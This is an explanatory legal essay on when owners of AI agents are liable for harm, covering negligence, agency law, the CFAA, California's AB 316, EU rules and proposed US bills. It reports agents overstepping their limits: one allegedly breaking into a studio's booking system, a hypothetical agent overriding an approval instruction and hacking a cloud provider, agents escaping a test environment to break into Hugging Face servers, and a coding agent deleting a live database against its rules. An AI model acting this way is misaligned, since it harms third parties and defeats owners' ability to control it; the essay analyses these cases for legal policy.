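# Liability of AI Agent Owners Who Fail to Prevent Harm

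## What is an agent owner, and what does liability mean?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as a browser or a database. Its owner is the person or organisation that deploys it and sets its task and permissions. Liability is legal responsibility for harm, which in a private lawsuit nearly always means paying money to whoever suffered it. An agent has no money and cannot be sued, so anyone it harms has to claim from a person or company, and the owner is an obvious candidate.

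Lawyers disagree about whether the owner should pay for any harm the agent does, or only for harm the owner failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. A small Australian case in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) illustrates where the choice would matter. A man asked his agent to get him into a fitness class that was already full. The agent allegedly broke into the studio's booking system and bumped a customer who had a place. If that is what happened, the break-in was the agent's way of getting the man the place he had asked for.

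### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, points out that chatbots often cause harm when someone acts on their output, for instance by running malicious code that a model wrote. An agent can cause harm directly, for instance by hacking a website. That removes the person whose decision to act on the output a court would have examined first.

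To qualify for the Index, a system had to meet four criteria. It had to make consequential decisions without continuous user input and pursue a high-level goal, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. It also needed write access to a computer and the ability to choose its own tools, and it had to handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. Conventional software is very different. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) compares it to a vending machine, which dispenses a drink when someone inserts a coin and presses a button because a programmer has fixed every response in advance. A system that learns from examples forms its own rules, so neither its developers nor its users fully determine what it will do.

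*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) identifies autonomy, planning and tools as the features of agents that matter most for liability. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) convened more than 20 people from government, universities, legal practice and industry for the discussion paper. Autonomy is how much happens between instruction and result without human intervention. The less a human approves along the way, the harder it is to say who decided on the harmful step. Planning is the ability to break a goal into sub-tasks and try another route when the first one fails. It accounts for most of an agent's usefulness, but it could also lead from a request for a gym class to a break-in. An agent's tools determine how much damage it can do, since an agent that can only read a calendar cannot wipe a database.

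The owner often has some say over all three, though how much depends on the product. Staufer and colleagues found that HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, required a human to approve actions by default but let customers run automatically triggered agents in the background without approval. A user of Perplexity's Comet browser could not easily step in once a task was running.

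### From developer to owner

Hardly any owners have built the whole agent they use. Nearly all the agents in the Index ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. "Owner" therefore does not mean the company that holds the rights to the model. Several parties are usually involved in a single agent, and IMDA's group sorted them by what each controls.

| Actor | Part in the chain | Main things under its control |
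| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Trains the model | Training data, safety testing, limits built into the model |
| Tooling provider | Supplies tools that the agent calls, such as a link to a browser | How the tool works, who may use it and how often |
| System provider | Builds model and tools into a finished agent | Standing instructions, choice of tools, features for human approval |
| Owner | Puts the agent to work | The task, access to data and accounts, supervision |
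| Third party | Suffers the harm | Very little |

One company can have several of these roles. OpenAI is both developer and system provider of ChatGPT Agent, and a bank that builds an agent in-house on someone else's model is both system provider and owner. The developer can change how the model behaves but has little idea what people will use it for, while the owner knows what the agent is for but cannot look inside the model. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent made with a service like Breeze as a joint product of the platform and its business customer, neither of which fully controls or can see the other's contribution.

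Lawmakers differ on who counts as an "owner". The Missouri Senate's *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, a bill for the 2026 session, covers anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over" an AI system. Read literally, that includes the developer. A bill before the Ohio Legislature puts responsibility for harm on the "owner or user who directed or employed the AI", which is closer to the ordinary idea of an owner as someone who gives the agent a job.

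A hospital that runs an agent across its records and a man who uses one to book a gym class are both owners in this sense, but the hospital has far more control. IMDA's group called the first a deployer and the second an end user, and the EU's AI Act likewise excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity from its definition of a deployer. A firm can test an agent, restrict its access to data and write policies for staff. A consumer takes what the system provider sells and can do little more than word the request carefully, watch, and approve or refuse actions when prompted. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, argues that a user's accountability should grow with the capacity to make informed choices about deployment. On that view, the hospital is far more accountable. When a clerk gives the firm's agent a task, the firm is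 still the better candidate for owner because it chose the agent and set the permissions.

This matters most to third parties, because they have no contract to rely on. Developers, system providers and owners can divide risk among themselves by contract, but in general only the parties to a contract can enforce it. The fitness studio may well have terms of use that bind the Australian user. The customer who lost a place has no agreement with him or with the companies behind his agent, and would have to sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs outside contract. An owner can also be the victim. IMDA's group mentioned a coding agent that deleted a company's production database despite safeguards, but a company in that position can at least rely on its contract with the supplier.

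### Why nobody can sue the agent

Only a legal person can be a defendant. Humans are legal persons, and so are companies, which can hold assets and send a lawyer to court. An agent can do neither. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Agentic AI Part II*, a note by an American law firm, points out that agents cannot pay fines or damages and cannot appear in court. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group whose statements on English law carry weight with courts, likewise took the view in July 2026 that AI has no legal personality and cannot owe duties or incur liability.

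Some American states have put this into law. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists such laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, and *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* adds Tennessee. A Missouri bill would also void any attempt to shift blame solely onto an AI system.

In a 2025 paper, the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, raised the opposite idea of giving AI legal personality. It was worried about "liability gaps", cases in which no person or company is liable for what an AI system has done. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025) quotes the Commission's doubt that current systems are advanced enough to warrant legal personality. A judgment against an agent would also be worthless unless the agent had money. Someone would have to provide that money, which would reopen the argument over who should pay.

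Animals present courts with a similar problem, since a dog can act on its own but cannot be sued. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal from three Harvard researchers, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, to sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them. The proposal compares low-risk systems with a clear owner to Pomeranians, and high-risk ones to pit bulls. Systems that nobody is accountable for are compared to foxes if they are low-risk and wolves if they are high-risk. The comparison is helpful as long as someone controls the system. Weinstock worries about an agent that splits a task among thousands of subagents, because no human could then easily reconstruct who or what did which part.

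### Proving negligence

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care towards someone who was owed it. A claimant must prove all of its elements, which are much the same across common-law countries (those whose law descends from that of the English courts).

The first question is whether the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care. Singapore's courts ask whether the damage was foreseeable, whether the two had a close enough relationship (proximity), and whether policy reasons count against a duty. IMDA's group applied this test to a hypothetical case similar to the Australian one. Alice tells her agent to sign her up for a popular class. The document with her details is unavailable, so the agent hacks the cloud company that stores it and exposes strangers' data. The group doubted that the system provider had a close enough relationship with those strangers,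 because a duty to them would amount to a duty to the world at large. The same doubt applies to Alice. It is arguably weaker for the man in Australia, who knew that the class was full and that getting him a place might mean taking someone else's.

The claimant must then show breach, meaning that the defendant fell below the standard of care, the level of precaution the law expects of a reasonable person in that position. Whether an owner met that standard depends on what access the agent had, which actions the owner told it to check before taking, and whether anyone was watching it. Sincere effort is no defence if a reasonable person would have done more.

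Causation links the breach to the harm. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened but for the breach, which can be awkward to apply to agents. Alice had told her agent to ask permission before any high-impact action. In its written reasoning, the agent cited that instruction but justified going ahead because she was asleep and the class might fill up. If that reasoning explains what the agent did, it would probably have overridden stronger instructions too, so a claimant who argued that Alice's were too weak would struggle to prove causation. The group cautioned that such reasoning is not always a faithful record of why a model acted as it did.

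A careless defendant who caused a loss is still not liable if the loss is too remote. Courts ask whether the type of harm was reasonably foreseeable, and generally do not require the exact way it happened to have been foreseen. When an agent tries to book a sold-out class, it is easy to foresee that someone could lose a place in the class, but harder to foresee that strangers could suffer identity theft.

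Finally, the claimant must prove the damage and put a monetary figure on it. The bumped customer missed one class, which is hardly enough to justify a lawsuit. A studio that had to repair its booking system would have a larger loss, with a repair bill to prove it.

### Four kinds of liability

Suppose a bakery's delivery van hits a cyclist. If the brakes failed because the bakery had skipped servicing them, the bakery was careless and is liable in negligence. If the van was in good order but the driver was looking at a phone, the driver was negligent and the bakery is vicariously liable, which means it must pay for its employee's wrong even though it was not at fault itself. If the van had new brakes that left the factory with a flaw, the cyclist can claim against the manufacturer under product liability, which holds makers and sellers responsible for harm caused by defective products. If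 a statute made every van's keeper pay for any injury the van caused, the bakery would be strictly liable even if it had serviced the van and the driver had been careful, though the cyclist would still have to show that the van caused the injury.

On the Taskforce's reading of English law, an owner cannot be vicariously liable for an agent as an employer can for an employee, because vicarious liability depends on a wrong by another legal person. Whittaker, a lawyer who supported the drafting, explains in the summary *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system itself, though an employer can still be liable for an employee who uses one wrongfully. Product liability mainly targets the makers. It is also less strict than its reputation, at least in America, where Herbosch expects courts to treat most harmful AI outputs as design defects and so to ask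 whether the product could reasonably have been made safer. That leaves negligence and strict liability as the main competing grounds for holding the owner liable.

### What liability rules are for

IMDA's group agreed on four considerations for judging when to impose liability. Accountability means that those who were at fault, or who took on an obligation, should answer for the result. Compensation means restoring victims, as far as money can, to where they were before. Deterrence means giving people a reason to take care beforehand by making them liable for carelessness. The group treated innovation as a balancing factor because an overly harsh rule may keep useful agents off the market or stop businesses from adopting them.

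These aims support the same result in easy cases. On almost any view, a firm that gives an untested agent unrestricted access to its customers' accounts should pay for the damage it does. The aims conflict when everyone in the chain took reasonable care and the agent did damage anyway, which the group thought possible in Alice's case. If accountability depends on fault, it then gives no reason to hold anyone liable, but the need for compensation is still a strong reason to do so. Deterrence could support either result. Some members feared that strict liability would treat firms that had invested in testing and safeguards exactly like those that had not, and so weaken the incentive to invest. Others replied that careful firms had also released or deployed agents they knew to be unpredictable, and that care alone should not exempt them from liability.

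## What does existing law require of owners?

An owner already has a general duty to take care. California's Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care" in managing their property or person, according to a legislative analysis of a 2025 bill. The rule has no exception for people who delegate that management to software.

To connect the harm to the owner under existing law, a claimant must persuade the court that the agent's actions count as the owner's, and must usually also prove that the owner was at fault. Judges have so far had little trouble attributing an agent's actions to its owner. They have ruled on fault much less often, and cases that depend on what a defendant knew or intended have been awkward.

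### When an agent's act counts as the owner's

American lawyers often start with agency law, which covers cases in which one person (the agent) acts for another (the principal). It fits AI agents less well than the shared name suggests. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz (FKKS) explain that an agency relationship arises when a principal agrees that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. Software cannot consent. The definition comes from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law. Its commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in ways the user did not expect.

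Courts can still borrow the tests that agency law uses to decide what a principal authorised. Authority can be express, as when an owner types a command or switches on a permission. It can be implied, if the owner has repeatedly let the agent do the same kind of task without stepping in. It can also be apparent, as when a business puts an agent on its website and customers reasonably believe that the agent is allowed to make the offers it makes. An owner who knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorised act may also ratify it, which means the law treats the act as authorised. The man in Australia did not expressly authorise a break-in, but it would be harder for him to rely on that if he found out how his agent had got him a place in the class and went anyway.

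Agency law works better when the "agent" is a company. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let discrimination claims go ahead against Workday, which supplies employers with software for screening job applicants, on the theory that it could be the employers' agent. Workday is a legal person, so the theory did not require its software to have agreed to anything. FKKS read the ruling as a sign that a supplier can be directly liable alongside the business that uses its tools.

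The best-known ruling against an owner is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. The airline's chatbot had told a bereaved passenger that they could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the airline's argument that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for the information on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot.

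Summaries of *Moffatt* tend to omit that it was also a negligence case. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and awarded about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. The decision is useful but limited authority for a duty on owners, because the tribunal did not need to work out in any detail what reasonable care would have involved, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

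In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries it shows with its search results. Google argued that users could check the answers and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. According to Schneier, the court answered that the summaries were "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The ruling could be expensive for Google. Using an error rate of about 10 per cent from recent tests, Schneier calculates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, although this assumes that every search comes with a summary.

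In both cases a company had published false statements on its own site, under its own name, so a court would understandably treat them as the company's statements. Schneier would go much further and have the law treat every AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. He argues that a company is liable for errors by the writers it hires and bound by contracts its staff sign in its name, so it should not escape these obligations by replacing those people with AI.

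This is persuasive for work that the owner delegated, but less so when an agent does something nobody asked for. If a human employee had broken into the booking system while doing the employer's work, the studio might have been able to hold the employer vicariously liable. With an agent, the studio would have to prove negligence, at least if the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is right about English law. An employer could therefore be in a better legal position after replacing a clerk with an agent, which is the incentive that worries Schneier.

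Contracts raise a further problem when the agent belongs to a consumer. An agent may click "I agree" on a shop's terms of use that its owner has never seen and may not know exist. FKKS expect that whether the terms bind the owner will depend on how much authority the owner delegated, what the shop could reasonably assume, and which confirmations the agent asked for, but they regard none of these points as settled.

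### Whose knowledge and intent?

Some legal rules depend on what a party knew. In *Quoine v. B2C2*, the Singapore Court of Appeal had to apply one of these rules to trades that computer programs had made without human involvement. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that set its prices. In 2017 a fault on the exchange cut off the program's normal price information. The program switched to an emergency price and sold ether for about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

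Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made an obvious mistake. This defence required B2C2 to have known about the mistake, but nobody at B2C2 had been watching. In 2020 a majority of the court looked instead at what B2C2's programmer had known and believed when he wrote the program. They found that he had not set the emergency price to exploit such a mistake, and B2C2 won.

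The judges tied this approach to deterministic programs, which always respond to the same input in the same way. It makes some sense to say that the programmer of such a program decided in advance what it would do, but that isn't true of an agent built on a language model. A court might look at what the agent's owner believed when setting the task, but *Quoine* does not establish that it should.

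Intent is a bigger problem under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking. The Act is primarily a criminal statute, but it also lets a victim sue over losses of at least $5,000 in a year. Its central provision applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or goes beyond the access they have, and obtains information from it. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) cites the Justice Department's policy that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised.

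The weakness became obvious in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that reports on the incident would read like an indictment with a confession attached if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But no employee had told the agents to break in. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department unit's work on cybersecurity, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the CFAA as it stands. Ohm does not think the Act fits either. Bills to amend it are now under consideration.

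Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) raises an apparent counterexample, the conviction of Robert Morris under the CFAA. In 1988 he released a program that spread out of control and brought down part of the early internet, although he had not meant to do the damage. But he wrote the program to enter other people's computers, so he intended the access, whereas someone who asks an agent to book a class or pass a test does not.

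Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI and cybersecurity, thinks this defence is getting harder for companies to use. He told Johnson that the first company whose agents hacked someone could say it had not known they might, but that after several incidents nobody can. This would be a good argument in negligence, where it matters whether the defendant should have expected the harm. It is weaker under the CFAA, because the Justice Department's policy concerns the defendant's awareness at the time of the access, and a company can know that its agents sometimes break into computers without knowing that one is doing so now. An ordinary owner may never have heard of these incidents, and so is even less likely to have the required state of mind.

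In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered who "accesses" a website when an agent visits it. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the agent in its Comet browser off Amazon's shopping site. Perplexity did not comply, and it did not make the agent identify itself so that Amazon could block it. In March a district judge granted an injunction against Perplexity, reasoning that the company had permission from Amazon's customers but not from Amazon. The Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, in an opinion by Judge Smith (2026).

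The decision depended on how Comet works. When a customer asks for a product, the agent sends screenshots of the page from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Amazon argued that the agent's autonomous actions belonged to Perplexity because Perplexity's servers direct it. The judges disagreed, reasoning that "whoever" in the CFAA means a person, that the agent is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that the customer was the person using the tool to enter Amazon's computers. They added that courts must read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

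This is good news for system providers, but it gives owners reason to worry. The judges did try to protect owners. They worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users accomplices to a crime, and they doubted that Congress had wanted that. But if the user is the one who accesses a site, the user is also the natural defendant when an agent goes somewhere it is not allowed. By the same reasoning, the man in Australia would have been the one accessing the studio's system. He would escape liability under the CFAA because he apparently neither intended the break-in nor knew about it.

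Smith limited the ruling to whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far. The court noted that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for agents. It left open whether a company like Perplexity could be liable in tort, and whether a company could control an agent so closely that the company itself was accessing a site. An agent that browses from its provider's own servers would be an obvious test of the second question. Amazon can still regulate agents through its terms of service, and a customer who broke those terms could face a contract claim.

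### Blaming the machine

California has barred the kind of argument that Air Canada tried. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46* (enacted as AB 316), which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The definition of AI is broad enough to include both simple chatbots and agents, and "used" clearly covers owners.

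The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition in AB 316 as "narrow but targeted". The statute does not make owners strictly liable, and a claimant must still prove every element of negligence. Amendments from September 2025 confirm that defendants may use any other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and may point to the fault of "any other person or entity".

If the fitness studio sued its customer in California, he could not defend himself by saying that the agent had acted on its own. He could argue that nobody would expect a request for a gym class to end in a break-in, that the system provider should have built in an approval step, or that the studio had protected its booking system badly. He could not assign a share of the blame to the agent, because the law does not treat it as a person or an entity.

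The effect of AB 316 depends largely on how judges treat foreseeability. Owners can no longer argue that the agent acted by itself, but they can still argue that they could not have known what it would do, and a competent defence lawyer will be able to present many of the same facts that way. The law does at least return the argument to the owner's own conduct. An owner who says that the agent's behaviour was unforeseeable has to explain what a reasonable person would have foreseen, and invites questions about what the owner did to find out.

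Circumstantial evidence may help claimants prove fault. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault without examining the car's data. An agent breaking into a booking system is about as blatant. But the inference shows only that something went wrong, and with an agent the fault could lie with the developer, the system provider or the owner. With a self-driving car, the claimant can usually start with the company that built and runs it.

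Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has taken a similar position to AB 316. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he said he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" (Brinsa, 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). He reasoned that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). He added that where AI companies had claimed a system had escaped human control, audit trails later showed that it had been following instructions.

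That last claim is too sweeping. In April 2026 a coding agent working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, had a problem with its login credentials. It found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume containing the company's live database and its backups. This took about nine seconds. Brinsa notes that PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, which the agent broke. But it stayed within the access available to it, because the key could delete live data and the cloud platform did not ask for confirmation. Ferguson's underlying point still holds in that people had made the damage possible, even if no one had asked for it.

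Ferguson's remarks are not law. Zweifel-Keegan thinks they create a "de facto federal standard" under which companies will need detailed logs of who authorised what, but one public appearance is weak support for that claim. Brinsa more accurately describes them as an enforcement instinct with no rule, statute or ruling behind it. As a commissioner in 2024, Ferguson dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, a writing service that could generate fake customer reviews. He argued that the provider of a tool with lawful uses was liable only if it knew or had reason to know that a customer would use the tool to break the law. The FTC dropped its order against Rytr in December 2025. Since then it has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR over incidents with agents, which should clarify what Ferguson means in practice.

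### California v. OpenAI

California may provide the first large test in court. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that Bonta accuses the company of unfair and unlawful business practices for failing to stop its agents and deceiving the public about what had happened. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, then obstructed his investigation by withholding details.

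Bonta also argues that OpenAI is a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that unreasonably interferes with the rights of the public. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

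OpenAI trained the model, built the agents and set them their task, so it was developer, system provider and owner at once. It cannot blame a careless customer for giving the agents too much access, or a supplier for selling it a faulty model. That makes the case a clearer test of whether a company must answer for an agent that nobody told to do harm. But the case is less useful to others because, if Bonta wins, it may be hard to tell whether OpenAI lost for making dangerous models or for running them carelessly, and only the second reason would be very relevant to a hospital or a bank. The passages that Boone quotes are mostly about developing, training and evaluating the models.

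The case could also show how far AB 316 reaches. The law would presumably bar OpenAI from defending itself by saying that its agents acted autonomously. But AB 316 concerns harm "to the plaintiff", and the plaintiff here is the state, which is not seeking compensation on behalf of Hugging Face, the company whose servers the agents entered. OpenAI's lawyers could therefore argue that the bar does not apply, at least to some of the claims.

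### The European Union

The EU has more law about AI than the United States, but little of it helps a victim sue an owner. Its AI Act calls professional owners "deployers", and their main duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. An agent that books gym classes or writes code would not normally be high-risk. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign human oversight to people with the right training and authority, and monitor how the system performs. They must also keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents.

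Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and Axios describes the high-risk rules as "still ahead". Regulators can already fine companies that fail to disclose certain AI interactions or to label AI-generated content. The Act will not give an injured person a right to damages even when the remaining duties apply, although a national court might treat a breach as evidence that a deployer was careless.

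The revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, gives injured people a claim, mainly against manufacturers. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer of a defective product pay for injury and certain other losses without proof of fault. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

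An owner who only uses an agent is not its manufacturer, but a business that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control takes on a manufacturer's liability. Retraining the model behind an agent could well count as a substantial modification. Far more owners write new instructions for the agent or connect it to another database, and whether those changes count is more doubtful. The Directive also compensates only individuals, and only for certain kinds of damage. It would not compensate a fitness studio for a repair bill, or a customer whose only loss was a missed class.

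The AI Liability Directive, a companion law that the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have dealt with owners more directly. It covered claims based on fault, including claims against businesses that use AI. If a claimant showed that a business had broken a duty meant to prevent the harm, and that this had probably influenced what the AI did, the court could have presumed the causal link, leaving the business to disprove it. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Whether the victim of a careless owner can recover damages, and how much the victim has to prove, therefore still depends on the law of each member state.

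## What new duties have lawmakers proposed?

The directive that the Commission withdrew was a cautious successor to a plan from the European Parliament. In October 2020 the Parliament voted 626 to 25 for a draft regulation that would have let people harmed by an AI system anywhere in the EU claim against its operator. The Parliament justified this by comparing operators to car owners, who also control a risk to other people. The American bills that followed the Hugging Face break-in mostly concentrate on developers and would leave out much of the operator liability in the Parliament's draft.

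### Europe's abandoned rules for operators

The draft applied to frontend operators, defined as anyone who had some control over the risk from an AI system and benefited from running it. This definition fits most owners and probably the man in Australia. A backend operator was a company that continuously defined the system's features and supplied data and essential support, much as a system provider does.

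Operators of high-risk systems would have been strictly liable, even if they proved that they had taken care or that the system had acted autonomously. Only force majeure, an extraordinary event outside their control, would have excused them. In return, the draft capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury, and at €1 million for property damage or for serious non-physical harm that led to a provable financial loss. Frontend operators would also have needed liability insurance.

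For every other system, the operator would have been liable only for fault, but the court would have presumed fault unless the operator disproved it. The claimant would not have had to show what the operator did wrong, which often requires records that only the operator has. An operator could avoid liability by proving that the system had been activated without its knowledge, despite all reasonable measures to prevent this. Otherwise it had to prove due diligence, which required all four of choosing a suitable system for the task, putting it into operation properly, monitoring it and installing all available updates.

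Alice, whose booking agent broke into a cloud company's storage while she slept, could probably have shown that the agent was suitable for booking a class. She would have had more difficulty showing that she had monitored it, and the draft did not specify how much monitoring was enough. The rule about updates no longer fits well, because the owner usually has nothing to install when an agent runs on its provider's servers, and a new version of the model may perform worse at the owner's task than the version the owner tested.

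The European Parliament cannot introduce EU legislation, so it could only ask the Commission to do so. The Commission's 2022 proposal contained neither the strict liability nor the general presumption of fault that Parliament had requested.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

American lawmakers became interested in agents after the Hugging Face break-in and the disclosures that followed. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) mentions one from Anthropic, whose models had got into the live systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. On 30 September 2026 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, chaired a subcommittee hearing on such attacks. Several senators from both parties wanted civil and criminal liability for "makers and users" of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

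The next day, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, the bill would make both "operators and developers" liable for hacking incidents. It would do this by amending the CFAA, the hacking statute whose intent requirement is hard to apply to agents.

The most detailed press account, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), describes separate rules for developers and operators. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking but did not put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss by hacking. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases against either.

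Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) instead describes the operator's liability as being for "reckless deployment". In criminal law, people are reckless when they are aware of a serious and unjustified risk and take it anyway. A firm that has read about the Hugging Face break-in and still gives a capable agent unrestricted, unmonitored access to the internet may well be reckless, even if it does not know that the agent will hack anyone. That firm could be liable under Roll Call's account of the bill but not under the other account.

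葉's version is also odd because software cannot be reckless in the legal sense. A more natural rule would require that the owner knowingly run the agent and recklessly cause the damage. The CFAA already has a similar offence, which covers someone who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage there. Dropping the requirement of intentional entry would make a large difference to owners, but little would change for them if the rule required that they know about the hacking in advance.

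The accounts also differ on whether the bill would be easier on owners than on developers. Roll Call describes recklessness as the test for both, with AI firms liable for "reckless design". On 葉's account, developers would face a stricter test than owners, because "should have known" and "reasonable safeguards" are the language of negligence. Most developers of advanced models could hardly deny knowing that their models can hack, so their cases would mainly be about whether the safeguards were reasonable. On either account, an owner who never thought about the risk would escape liability, however careless that was. A hospital that had asked its supplier about hacking and ignored the answer could be worse off than one that had never asked.

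If 葉 is right about the developer's part of the bill, that part has a different weakness, because it would base a serious crime on ordinary carelessness, which is unusual. Murphy said that executives could go to prison. Congress might reasonably want civil claims to depend on what a company should have known and criminal charges on what it actually knew, but 葉's account suggests that the bill would use the same test for both.

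The bill also covers only hacking, so it would not help a passenger misled by an airline's chatbot or a job applicant wrongly rejected by a screening agent. It would not apply to the man in Australia unless he had realised that his agent might break into something.

The bill has not become law, and reports disagree about whether it has been introduced. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes it as introduced, while *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) says the senators had announced plans to introduce it.

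### Failure to prevent

British courts can punish companies without proof of what their managers knew. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a large organisation commits the offence of "failure to prevent fraud" if an employee, agent or other associated person commits fraud intending to benefit it. The organisation has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or if it was reasonable to have none. The offence came into force in September 2025 and followed a similar one for bribery.

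This structure would suit AI agents well, because the trial would be about the organisation's precautions, which the organisation would have to prove. But the existing offence does not cover AI agents. It requires an associated person to commit fraud, which involves dishonesty, and an AI agent is not a person that can commit a crime. Parliament would have to replace the underlying crime with a description of what the agent did, such as entering a computer without permission. It would also have to decide whether to exempt small businesses and consumers, since the fraud offence covers only large organisations.

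### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Hawley introduced with the Democrat Dick Durbin, would cover many more kinds of harm. It would create a federal claim for injury, property damage, financial or reputational loss and serious emotional distress caused by an AI system. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about the product. They would also be strictly liable if a system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when they sold or distributed it.

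The bill calls owners "deployers", a term that includes consumers who use AI for themselves. While the developer is available to sue, a deployer would be liable in only two situations. The first is when the deployer makes a "substantial modification", which is a deliberate change to the system's purpose, function or manner of use that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. A change that only reduces risk does not count. The second is when the deployer intentionally misuses the system, contrary to its intended use, and that misuse causes the harm.

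These conditions would exclude most of the mistakes owners are likely to make. A hospital that gave an agent far more access to patient records than it needed would usually still be using the agent for the purpose the supplier intended, and under the bill an intended use is neither a modification nor misuse. If the developer did not specify an intended use, the court would infer one from the market and how the product was distributed. Almost any office job would presumably be an intended use of an agent sold for general office work.

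A bank that builds its own agent on someone else's model would probably be a developer of the finished agent, because the bill defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system. Although this definition includes the word "owns," under another clause deployers who license a system would not be liable merely because they own or use it.

Under the bill, the owner, as deployer, may be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been if the developer is outside the court's jurisdiction, insolvent or otherwise impossible to hold to account. The deployer could then try to recover the money from the developer, but would get little back if the developer was bankrupt. The judge must dismiss the deployer from the case on request if the developer is in court and able to pay, and the deployer has neither modified nor misused the system.

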